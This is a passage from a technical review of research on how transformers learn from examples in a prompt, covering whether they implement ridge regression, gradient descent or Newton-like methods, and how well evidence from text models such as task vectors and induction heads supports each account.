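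Garg and colleagues trained their model on examples without noise, then tested it on noisy ones. Its error rose and then fell as the number of examples passed 20. Least squares shows the same pattern because it is most sensitive to noise when there are about as many examples as unknowns. The optimal ridge penalty would have avoided much of this rise. Sharing a characteristic error with least squares is better evidence of similarity than low error, which any good method has. The result also suggests that the penalty comes from training, and that the model doesn't estimate the noise level from the prompt.

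The best match also changed with the size of the network. Akyürek and colleagues varied the depth on noise-free prompts:

- A one-layer model was closest to a single gradient step, although the match was poor in absolute terms.
- Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression.
- Models with eight or more layers were closest to least squares.

Ridge regression isn't the best method when there is no noise, so the models with two to four layers probably resembled it because they couldn't compute anything better. A few gradient steps from zero also leave the weights too small, much as a ridge penalty does, so a model can resemble ridge regression without computing a penalty.

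### Reading the weights from the hidden states

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to predict the moment vector $X^\top Y$ and the least-squares weights from the transformer's hidden states. They used a smaller problem with 4 input numbers. Each probe learns which positions in the prompt to read and passes a weighted average of the hidden states there through a small network.

The moment vector became readable around layer 7, and the weight vector around layer 12. A two-layer probe read both better than a linear one did, so the model, unlike the hand-built constructions, doesn't store these quantities as plain lists of numbers. Neither could be read accurately from the input layer, so the probe wasn't doing the whole calculation itself. The gap between the layers also suggests that the probe couldn't easily work out the weights from the moment vector, since both should then have become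 readable at about the same layer.

The researchers also trained a control transformer on prompts whose rule never changed, with every weight equal to 1. This model could predict without using the examples, and probes recovered the moment vector from it much less well. So the moment vector isn't simply a by-product of passing the numbers through a transformer. The control is less useful for the weight vector, because once such a prompt has four examples, the least-squares weights are always $(1,1,1,1)$, and a probe can output that constant whatever the model's activations contain.

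Akyürek and colleagues call the probing evidence preliminary. In their main experiments, they read the encoded weights but do not change those weights and check whether the prediction changes to match, which would show whether the model uses them. The model's order of computation also fits several algorithms, because gradient descent and direct ridge regression both start from the moment vector.

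### Different methods, same answer

Matching least squares doesn't show which method a transformer uses, since gradient descent can reach the same weights. The two methods can agree even when the prompt has too few examples to determine the weights, because gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the example inputs to the weights. Given the single example $(1,0) \to 2$, it can change only the first weight, so it approaches $(2,0)$, the shortest weight vector that fits the example and the one least squares selects.

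To tell a direct solution from an iterative one that has converged, researchers have to compare the network's weights with weights constructed to carry out a particular method, or compare its intermediate results at each layer with those of an algorithm.

The size of the hidden states also rules out some ways transformers could do the regression. The construction for exact ridge regression needs about 1,300 numbers at each position for inputs of 20 numbers. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), reports that 12-layer transformers with one head per layer could imitate least squares on such inputs with hidden states of 32 or 64 numbers, but not with smaller ones. These models can't be storing a full 20-by-20 matrix at one position, as the construction does, although they could spread the information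 over many positions.

### Gradient steps in linear attention

The best evidence that trained transformers perform gradient descent comes from the simplest models. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on prompts of 10 noise-free examples, with each example's 10-number input and its output in the same token. They compared it with a layer whose weights they had constructed to perform one step of gradient descent, with the step size tuned for the same prompts. The two layers made almost identical predictions.

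They then compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. Multiplying one of the layer's matrices by a constant and dividing another by the same constant doesn't change the layer's output, so they first corrected for such differences in scale. The two sets of weights then matched. Averaging them gave a layer that worked equally well, which wouldn't normally happen if the two layers computed their predictions in different ways.

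The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent. When the inputs covered a wider range than in training, the fixed step size became too large and the errors of both rose together. When von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer repeatedly, with its updates damped, the error fell as it does over repeated gradient steps. The claim that this model takes a gradient step describes both how it works and what it outputs.

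Deeper models didn't follow plain gradient descent. Two- and five-layer networks did better than two and five gradient steps, respectively, and the researchers could match them only with GD++, the variant that also changes the inputs at each layer. For the five-layer network, they had to tune ten numbers, a step size and an input correction for each layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked, so the evidence for this network is mostly about its behaviour. With softmax attention and layer normalisation, the agreement was weaker.

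### Newton's method in a 12-layer transformer

Fu and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers use something faster than gradient descent. They trained the same kind of 12-layer model as Garg and colleagues, on the same prompts, and compared its layers with the steps of two algorithms. One was gradient descent and the other was the iterative Newton method, which gradually improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

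$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top Y$$

With the examples $1 \to 2.1$ and $2 \to 3.9$, $S$ is the single number 5 and its inverse is 0.2. If $M_0 = 0.1$, the next three estimates of the inverse are 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. Multiplying all four estimates by the moment, 9.9, gives weights of 0.99, 1.485, 1.856 and 1.972, which approach the exact weight of 1.98.

Gradient descent with the step size used in the first section halves the remaining gap at every step. Newton's method squares it, as a fraction of the final value:

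| Gap left | Gradient steps from 0 | Newton iterations from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/256 | 8 | 3 |
| 1/65,536 | 16 | 4 |

Each additional Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to reach the same accuracy. So if a transformer's layers perform Newton iterations at a steady rate, the number of gradient steps needed to match them should grow exponentially with depth, rather than linearly as it would if the layers took gradient steps at a steady rate.

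Fu and colleagues froze the transformer and trained a new linear readout on each layer's hidden states to get a prediction from every layer. For each layer, they then found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent produced the most similar errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more Newton steps than the one before. The matching number for gradient descent grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The last few layers' predictions were almost those of least squares.

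A second experiment used prompts on which gradient descent is slow. Half of the directions in the input space had 100 times the variance of the other half, and these directions changed with every prompt, so the model couldn't learn one fixed correction. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The 12-layer transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number its last layers had matched on ordinary prompts.

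These results count strongly against plain gradient descent in this model, since 12 layers can't carry out 2,000 steps. They don't single out Newton's method, because BFGS, which also uses information about curvature, gave the same straight-line match. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature. They also proved that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers. That construction would give a 12-layer model only four iterations, so the trained model must be using its layers more efficiently.

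The readouts are another reason for caution, because each is a probe trained to get the best prediction it can from a layer, and the transformer may never form that prediction at that layer. How fast information about the answer becomes readable is good evidence of how fast the network progresses, but weaker evidence of which steps it takes.

### How far apart are the two accounts?

Von Oswald and colleagues' clearest results concern networks with one to five layers of linear attention, while Fu and colleagues used 12 layers with softmax attention, so both groups could be right about their own models.

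The algorithms themselves are also closer than their names suggest. Written out in full, the result of $k$ ordinary gradient steps contains powers of the matrix $S$ up to about the $k$th. Fu and colleagues point out that $k$ Newton iterations reach the power $2^{k+1} - 1$, which is where the extra speed comes from. But GD++ isn't limited in the way that ordinary gradient descent is. When it changes the inputs, $S$ becomes

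$$(I - \gamma S)\, S\, (I - \gamma S)$$

which already contains the third power of $S$. Doing the same to the new matrix gives the ninth power, then the 27th. So the highest power grows exponentially with the number of layers, as in Newton's method.

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers one of its theorems as a plausible explanation for the Newton-like behaviour. Fu and colleagues cite the work as support for their own claim, describing it as showing that a variant of gradient descent can implicitly approximate the inverse and reach second-order speed. Part of the remaining dispute is whether to call such a method gradient descent. The experiments do distinguish methods that keep adjusting to the curvature of each prompt from methods that don't, and the deeper transformers belong to the first group.

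The method a network learns also depends on its architecture. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time with limited memory, on the same prompts. Its errors were much larger than the transformer's, and it was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, as happens with gradient descent on one example at a time.

### Building the examples first

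Von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer result depends on each token containing both an input and its output. In Garg and colleagues' prompts, as in most sequences, inputs and outputs are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer network on alternating input and output tokens. Its accuracy matched that of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the network's error dropped to that level, the first layer's result at each token began to depend on the next token and no others. They interpret this as the first layer copying each output next to its input and the second layer taking the gradient step. They couldn't get this to work with linear attention in the first layer, so they used softmax, which makes it easy for a head to pick out one position.

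In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and a larger group extend this account to transformers trained to predict the next element of a sequence. No element is marked as an input or an output, so the network has to form input-output pairs before it can fit a model. Suppose each element is the same linear function of the one before. The sequence $a, b, c, d$ then contains three pairs, $a \to b$, $b \to c$ and $c \to d$. According to the paper, earlier layers assemble these pairs, and later layers optimise a model on them to predict what follows $d$. "Mesa-optimisation" means an optimisation process that runs inside a trained network.

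Fu and colleagues cite this paper for the further claim that transformers have a strong bias towards gradient-based methods, which their own results call into question. That dispute doesn't affect the first stage, because a second-order method needs the same input-output pairs.

### Outside the training range

Least squares works at any scale, so it fits $y = 2000x$ as well as $y = 2x$. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested whether transformers can do the same. They trained over 30 small models on functions of one variable, $f(x) = ax + b$, then tested them on functions with larger and larger coefficients.

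In the table, training used values of $a$, $b$ and $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The columns give the standard deviation of $a$ and $b$ in the test, and the entries are average squared errors.

| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 layers | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Transformer, 18 layers | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Average of the three nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
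| Always answering 0 | 2.19 | 19.22 | 52.23 | 199.31 |

Least squares would make no error in any column. When the coefficients were three times as large as in training, the 12-layer model's error was still under 2% of the error from always answering 0. When they were ten times as large, it rose to 37% of that baseline, and averaging the three nearest examples gave a far lower error.

The errors came from the limited range of outputs in the training data. When Naim and colleagues trained a model on functions $f(x) = ax + b$, with $a$, $b$ and $x$ all between −5 and 5, the largest possible output in training was $5 \times 5 + 5 = 30$. Given examples of $f(x) = 9x$, the model's predictions followed the line well until they reached 30 and then stayed there, and they did the same at −30. Much further out, they became erratic. Naim and colleagues call these limits boundary values and report them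 for every model they tested.

Training on a wider range moved the limits outwards but reduced accuracy near zero. A six-layer model trained on the range from −5 to 5 had an error of 15 in the hardest test, compared with 50 for the same model trained on the narrower normal distribution. In the easiest test, its error was 0.02, while the narrowly trained model's error rounded to zero.

Naim and colleagues conclude that the transformers are not doing linear regression, because a model that had found $a$ and $b$ could apply them to any input. They suggest that the models instead interpolate between relationships stored during training, but say they haven't shown this.

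Their own example is partly evidence against this. The slope in $f(x) = 9x$ is far outside the training range of −5 to 5, so the model can't have seen that function or a similar one. Yet it predicted outputs below 30 well. It apparently handled the new slope and failed only on outputs it hadn't seen in training, as a network would if it fit a line but couldn't produce large numbers.

A network built to perform regression can also be accurate on only a limited range of inputs. The construction that multiplies numbers with the GeLU function is accurate only for small numbers, and von Oswald and colleagues' trained layer becomes inaccurate on larger inputs even though its weights match a gradient step. The boundary values therefore rule out exact regression at every scale, but a transformer could still do approximate regression at the scale of its training data.

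### How many rules the training data contains

A transformer could also do well on its training prompts by storing the rules it has seen and working out which one applies. Suppose the training data used only the weights 1.5 and 3, with slightly noisy outputs. Given $1 \to 2.1$ and $2 \to 3.9$, the best prediction for an input of 3 is 4.5, because 1.5 is the more likely of the two weights. Least squares would give 5.94 and do worse on average.

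With so few rules in training, a model that behaves like ridge regression isn't making the best possible use of its training data. This behaviour makes sense only if the model can't store all the rules, or if it learns the general method first. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós et al., 2023) studied this question, and later work cites it among the papers that showed that in-context learning depends on the diversity of the training data.

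Garg and colleagues drew the weights in every training prompt from a fixed list, while the inputs stayed random. With 1,000 weight vectors on the list, the model learned to handle new ones to some extent. With 10,000, it did nearly as well as the model that saw 32 million. The best match on a list of 10,000 would give an error of about 0.5 on a new weight vector, so this model was clearly not just choosing from the list. When they limited the number of complete prompts instead, the model needed about a million to get close to the original accuracy.

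### Several mechanisms in one architecture

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced what happens inside a network as the number of rules in its training data changes. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains instead of regression prompts. Each sequence moved among 10 possible states, following a table that gives the probability of each next state after the current one. A fixed set of $K$ such tables produced all the training data.

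Depending on the number of training chains, $K$, and on how long training had lasted, the same architecture used one of four methods. Two of them predict from the sequence alone, using either how often each state had appeared or which states had followed the current one, and these work for new chains. The other two use one of those kinds of information to identify which training chain produced the sequence and then predict from that chain's stored transition table, so they work only for the training chains.

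Two thresholds separated these outcomes:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went on to memorise them.
- Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, it first acquired the general method and then, with enough further training, replaced it with memorised tables.
- Above that, it should keep the general method, because it can't store so many tables. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since nobody can train a network forever to check.

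Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between memorising the chains and learning the general method. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while learning the general method takes about the same time however many there are. When they slowed down the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by indicating which chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose about tenfold. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. With 94 chains, some training runs found the general method early and others never did, although all used the same architecture and chains.

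The mechanisms inside the network also differed. In the general method based on pairs of states, the first attention layer attached to each state the one before it, much as in the copying stage von Oswald and colleagues describe. The second layer then found earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieved what had followed them. In the memorising version, the second attention layer averaged information from the whole sequence into one vector, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. A later part of the network combined this vector with the current state to make the prediction.

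To test the task vector, they gave the network a sequence from chain A but replaced its task vector with one from a chain B sequence. The network then predicted the next state according to chain B's table. The implicit linear model needs this kind of test, in which someone changes the encoded rule and checks whether the prediction changes to match.

The result doesn't transfer directly to regression, because probes suggested that the vector indicated which stored chain the prompt likely came from and did not contain that chain's probabilities. Swapping the vector makes the network look up a different table, whereas an implicit linear model would be a new rule fitted to the prompt. But Gibson and colleagues also built a simplified network with only the task-vector mechanism. It could learn to predict new chains if it saw enough different ones in training and the vector was large enough to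 hold all 100 probabilities in a table. A vector of this kind could therefore hold a fitted rule. The corresponding experiment in regression would replace the encoded weights with a vector that matches no rule from training, and check the predictions for several queries.

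## Do models trained on text learn from prompts in the same way?

The regression experiments trained transformers only on prompts of worked examples, so the models could not reduce their error without learning from those examples. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word in ordinary text, and its ability to learn a task from a prompt was a by-product. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims. The weaker is that some transformer weights make learning from a prompt equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger is that training on text produces such weights, and that the equivalence holds for any well-defined task. The hand-built constructions and the regression experiments support only the weaker claim.

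People also disagree about what the gradient descent is supposed to change. In the regression experiments it adjusts a small linear model encoded in the hidden states, while in the best-known study of text models it adjusts the text model itself. Deutch, Magar and colleagues warn in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) that using one name for both ideas causes confusion, and evidence against one is often not evidence against the other.

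### Reading examples and fine-tuning on them

Fine-tuning a model means continuing to train its weights on examples of a task. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that putting the examples in a prompt has a similar effect. They start from linear attention and rearrange a head's output for the query $q$, where the examples have keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q = \Delta W\, q$$

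The head therefore gives the same output as if the examples had changed a weight matrix by $\Delta W$. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of such products to its weights, so Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. They had to drop the softmax to get this result and acknowledge that real attention may be more complex.

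But the rearrangement works for any values and keys whatsoever. Blaine, who runs the discussion group AI Safety Tokyo, asks in the forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* which function these meta-gradients are supposed to be gradients of. One can always write one down. $\Delta W$ is the negative gradient of

$$L(W) = -\sum_i v_i \cdot (W k_i)$$

However, this loss has no minimum, and its gradient is the same whatever $W$ is. In regression, the gradient contains the errors $y_i - w \cdot x_i$, which shrink as the fit improves. To show that a text model does something similar, researchers would have to show that its value vectors contain such errors, which they can't do with the algebra.

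The case therefore rests on Dai and colleagues' measurements. They tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or which topic a news article belongs to. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example. The fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. They compared both versions with the original model given no examples.

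| Measure, averaged over six tasks | 1.3B model | 2.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also made | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| The same, against random changes | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| Similarity of attention within the query, after fine-tuning | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| The same, before fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| Agreement on which example tokens get most attention | 0.193 | 0.214 |

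The similarities are cosines, and the last row is a rank correlation.

The 92% in the first row is less impressive than it looks. On SST2, a set of short reviews, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. The examples cut the error rate from 29.5% to 7.3%, so they must have fixed at least three quarters of the original errors. It is not very surprising, then, that they fixed 92% of the errors that fine-tuning fixed. The measure also leaves out the errors that the examples fixed and fine-tuning didn't. There must be many of these, because the two accuracies are 19 points apart.

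Random changes are also a very weak baseline for the second row. Blaine points out that most random changes make a model worse, while fine-tuning and prompting both improve it, and any changes that improve a model might resemble one another. Blaine adds that several of the similarities Dai and colleagues list, such as the order of the examples and the effect on keys and values alone, follow from how they set up the fine-tuning.

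Dai and colleagues also argue that if attention performs gradient descent, momentum might improve it too. Momentum is a standard way of speeding up gradient descent by averaging over past steps. They trained two models with 350 million parameters and added a running average of past values to the attention in one of them. That model averaged 54.7% accuracy on six tasks with examples in the prompt, compared with 51.9% for the other. They note that adding the average also makes attention favour recent tokens, which earlier work had already found useful for language modelling. The change might therefore have helped even if attention has nothing to do with gradient descent.

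### Untrained models get similar scores

Deutch and colleagues reran the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues measured changes in attention output. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting the original one. Suppose the original vector $z$ has length 1, and the prompt and the fine-tuning add vectors $r$ and $r'$ of length $\sqrt{3}$, perpendicular to $z$ and to each other. Both new vectors have length 2, so the measured changes are

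$$\frac{z+r}{2} - z = \frac{r - z}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{z+r'}{2} - z = \frac{r' - z}{2}$$

These have a cosine of 1/4 because both contain $-z$, even though the real changes $r$ and $r'$ have nothing in common. Without the scaling, the average similarity over the six tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also changed the attention measure to compare changes in attention instead of the attention weights themselves. They added a better baseline, a network of the same design with random weights. Such a network can't learn from a prompt, so any similarity it shows must have a cause other than learning.

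| Task | Output, trained | Output, untrained | Attention, trained | Attention, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones. This fits the output scores, where the trained model leads on only one task. For attention, however, the trained model leads on three of the five tasks, by a wide margin on SST5. Training apparently makes prompting and fine-tuning shift attention in more similar ways on some tasks, so this part of Dai and colleagues' evidence still partly holds.

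Deutch and colleagues also found a structural reason to doubt that learning from a prompt matches fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, the examples' effect on a layer depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers above it, because it is computed backward from the final prediction. They therefore tried a version of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next word and learns only from that. This raised the similarity to prompting from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues say the increase may have irrelevant causes. They leave open the possibility of a looser correspondence between prompting and gradient descent.

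### Shuffling the examples

The order of the examples makes no difference to least squares or to ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all the examples before each step. It does affect text models. *Order Matters* (2025) cites Zhao and colleagues (2021) for the finding that GPT-3's accuracy can change by tens of percentage points when only the order of the examples changes, and Lu and colleagues (2022) for the finding that bad orders can reduce accuracy almost to chance. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these figures may not describe current models.

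Shen and colleagues argue that if two procedures are equivalent, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. They measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities on a news classification task varied over 10 orders of the same 8 examples. The probabilities varied much more when the examples were in the prompt than after the model was fine-tuned on them.

Gradient descent does, however, depend on order if it takes the examples one at a time. Take the two regression examples from before, $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 1$, with steps of half the error times the input. In that order, the prediction for $(0,1)$ is 0. In reverse order, the weights go from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and then $(1.25, 0.5)$, so the prediction is 0.5. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested fine-tuning methods that can depend on order, and LLaMA's response to prompts still varied significantly more with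 order.

Some of the variation may come from the architecture. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that models that can attend only to earlier tokens are more sensitive to order than models that can attend in both directions within the prompt. The paper suggests this is because the model processes early examples without information from later ones. A decoder that took gradient steps would have the same problem, because from the second layer on, the errors stored at its early examples would be based on less data. The order effects therefore rule out an exact match with least squares or ordinary gradient descent. An approximate, distorted version is harder to rule out, although a change of tens of points would be a very large distortion.

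Shen and colleagues also compared the predictions of prompting and fine-tuning on four classification tasks with up to 8 examples, measuring accuracy and how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched. Prompting and fine-tuning agreed less with each other than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. The fine-tuned model was also less accurate. It classified only 42% of news articles correctly after 8 examples and 69% after 512.

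This doesn't directly contradict Dai and colleagues, because the fine-tuning was very different. Dai and colleagues took one small step per example, while Shen and colleagues went over the examples 200 times, which can change a model drastically. It also leaves open whether text models fit an implicit linear model. Shen and colleagues tried to cover that case by fine-tuning only the value matrix in a single layer. But an implicit linear model would be encoded in the hidden states and could predict something quite different from next words, so fine-tuning the value matrix is a loose substitute for training one. They acknowledge that they couldn't test every part of the network where such a model might be.

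Their argument from the weights seems weaker. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's real matrices are much less sparse. But the zeros depend on storing $x$ and $y$ in separate slots of the hidden state. If we rotate the hidden states and adjust the matrices to match, the matrices have hardly any zeros and the network still computes the same thing.

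### Recognising a task or learning it

The French vocabulary prompt may only indicate which familiar task to do. Blaine makes the same point with a list of questions about capital cities, each followed by its answer. The model already has the information that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but without the earlier questions and answers, "What is the capital of Germany?" could just as well be the first line of a quiz, followed by another question. A regression prompt isn't ambiguous in this way, because the only possible task is to predict the next $y$.

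Xie and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a theory in which the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. In simplified form, the prediction is an average over tasks that the model learned in training:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t} p(y \mid x, t)\; p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a model is given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to French–English translation and 0.8 to a random list of words. If each example is 50 times more likely under translation, the odds after two examples are $0.25 \times 50^2 = 625$ to 1 in favour of translation. The model then continues with "dog" using what it learned about French in training, without fitting anything to the examples.

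To test whether a model learns a task from the pairs of texts and labels in its prompt, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels with random ones, so that a good review might be labelled "negative". If the model learns this way, random labels should ruin its accuracy. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy did not fall dramatically. With random labels, the reviews still show what kind of text to expect and the labels show which answers are allowed, which may be enough to identify the task.

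Swapping the labels consistently is a more demanding test. If every good review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive", a model that only recognises the task will still call good reviews "positive", while a model that learns from the pairs should call them "negative". Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models learn the swapped labels. According to Dherin and colleagues, Min and colleagues' conclusion holds for small models, but large ones start to learn from the changed labels.

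So large models must do more than recognise a known task. But swapping two labels takes very little learning. The model already learned in training to tell good reviews from bad ones, and the prompt only reverses the names. In the regression prompts, by contrast, the examples had to determine 20 unknown numbers. Both label tests also rely only on changing the prompt and observing the answers, so they can show what the model takes from the examples but not how.

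### One vector for a whole task

Interventions on hidden states give more direct evidence about how a text model stores the task. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) ran a model on a prompt with examples of a task and saved the last token's hidden state at an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on a new query without examples and inserted the saved vector at the same place. The model performed the task from the original prompt, such as translating a word, although the new prompt didn't mention it.

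Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from the outputs of a few attention heads. They picked the heads by testing which ones restored the right answer when the prompt's examples were scrambled, then averaged each head's output over many prompts and summed the averages. Adding this function vector to a hidden state also made the model perform the task without examples.

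These experiments are good evidence that a model can compress a task into one activation and use it. They fit the recognition account well, because the vector for "translate into English" could activate an ability learned in training. The task vector worked this way in Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain experiments, where it was a pointer to a stored table. The vector could also contain a rule fitted to the examples, but showing that would require tasks whose rule the model can't already know.

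### Copying from earlier in the prompt

A model can also learn from a prompt by repeating its patterns. Suppose the text contains "apple bird" and "apple" appears again later. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described an induction circuit, which predicts "bird" using two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's hidden state, so the state at "bird" records that "apple" came before it. At the second "apple", an induction head attends to tokens that followed an earlier "apple", in this case "bird", and raises the probability that "bird" comes next.

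Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads drive in-context learning in general. Literal copying can't be the whole explanation, because "dog" appears nowhere in the French prompt. They therefore also describe heads that match more abstract patterns, such as a French word followed by its translation. This broader account covers many more tasks but explains less about how the model works out the answer.

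*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder task than copying one word. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings of symbols from an artificial language, and the model has to continue with valid strings. A small random machine with up to 12 states generates each language, writing a symbol each time it moves between states. The test languages don't appear in training, so the model has to learn them from the prompt.

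The transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained seem to count which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the latest ones, although a transformer could in principle infer the machine, which would be like recovering the weights in regression. Suppose a prompt ends in "n h", and "n h" came before "c" twice and "e" once earlier in the prompt. An n-gram model, which predicts from short runs of symbols, then gives "c" a probability of 2/3. In an 8-layer transformer, two early heads each attended to the previous token, so later hidden states could reflect the two symbols before them. A head in layer 5 then attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest pair. It did so regardless of which state the machine had been in, which would be odd if the transformer had inferred the machine.

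The transformer's predictions also fitted this account. Akyürek and colleagues measured the total variation distance between predictions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The 12-layer transformer was 0.16 from a small network that was given only the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples. It was 0.31 from a standard algorithm for inferring the hidden machine, and 0.36 from the language's true probabilities. Two transformers with different random starting weights differed by 0.11, so the match with the small network is close but not exact.

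These transformers were trained on artificial languages, so the result provides little direct evidence about text models. In their one experiment on ordinary text, Akyürek and colleagues built fixed n-gram heads into new models with 340 million parameters. This lowered the perplexity of a Llama-style transformer from 16.96 to 15.82. Text models evidently benefit from this kind of matching, and the size of the gain suggests that an ordinary transformer of that size doesn't already do it as well as it could. But adding a component and retraining doesn't show what a model without it does. Removing heads that a model developed during training would show this, and researchers have done so with induction heads in Llama.

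### A map from a random walk

Park and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a 4-by-4 grid. They gave a language model a long random walk on the grid, a sequence in which each word is next to the previous one. The model's predictions gradually shifted towards the current word's neighbours. When Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each word and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most, the words formed the grid. This looks a lot like a model fitted in context. Park and colleagues argued that the language model predicts the next word by reorganising its representations to match the grid.

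Other researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and proposed that induction circuits are enough. If "apple bird" has occurred in the walk, then "bird" is a neighbour of "apple", so recalling what followed "apple" before always gives a valid next word. They tested this by switching off attention heads:

- Without the top 32 induction heads, predictions got much worse, but the plot still showed the grid.
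- Without the top 32 previous-token heads, predictions stopped improving with more text, and the grid was disrupted.
- Without 32 other heads chosen at random, predictions got only slightly worse.

The first result is the most informative because it shows that the grid in the hidden states isn't enough for good predictions. The second result doesn't show whether the grid helps, because removing the previous-token heads also breaks the induction circuit.

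The grid may be a side effect of previous-token heads, which mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it. The previous word in the walk is always a neighbour, so the average state for "apple" over the walk becomes a mixture of its own state and those of its neighbours, which brings neighbours closer together. To check this, the researchers assigned random vectors to the 16 words and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round was enough to produce the grid in the plot.

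This explanation can't be complete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text, while the grid becomes clear only after many words. The result also may not apply to tasks that require more than recalling pairs of words. But Lepori and colleagues (2026) also found that models had trouble using such maps for other spatial reasoning. The grid is easy to see in the hidden states, but the model may hardly use it.

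### Any prompt as a change of weights

The proofs that connect attention with gradient descent mostly assume linear attention and regression prompts, and critics such as Shen and colleagues have attacked them for that. Dherin and colleagues reply with a result that holds for any kind of attention and any prompt. They consider one transformer block, in which attention produces a vector and a feed-forward network then multiplies that vector by a matrix $W$. Call the attention output at the query $a$ without the prompt and $a'$ with it. The prompt has exactly the same effect on the block's output as removing the prompt and adding this to $W$:

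$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

The proof takes one line, because $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a' - a)\,\frac{a^\top a}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = Wa'$$

The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank one, which means that it is a column multiplied by a row and can only respond to one direction of input. (The formula leaves out the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, but Dherin and colleagues extend the result to blocks that have one.)

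For example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

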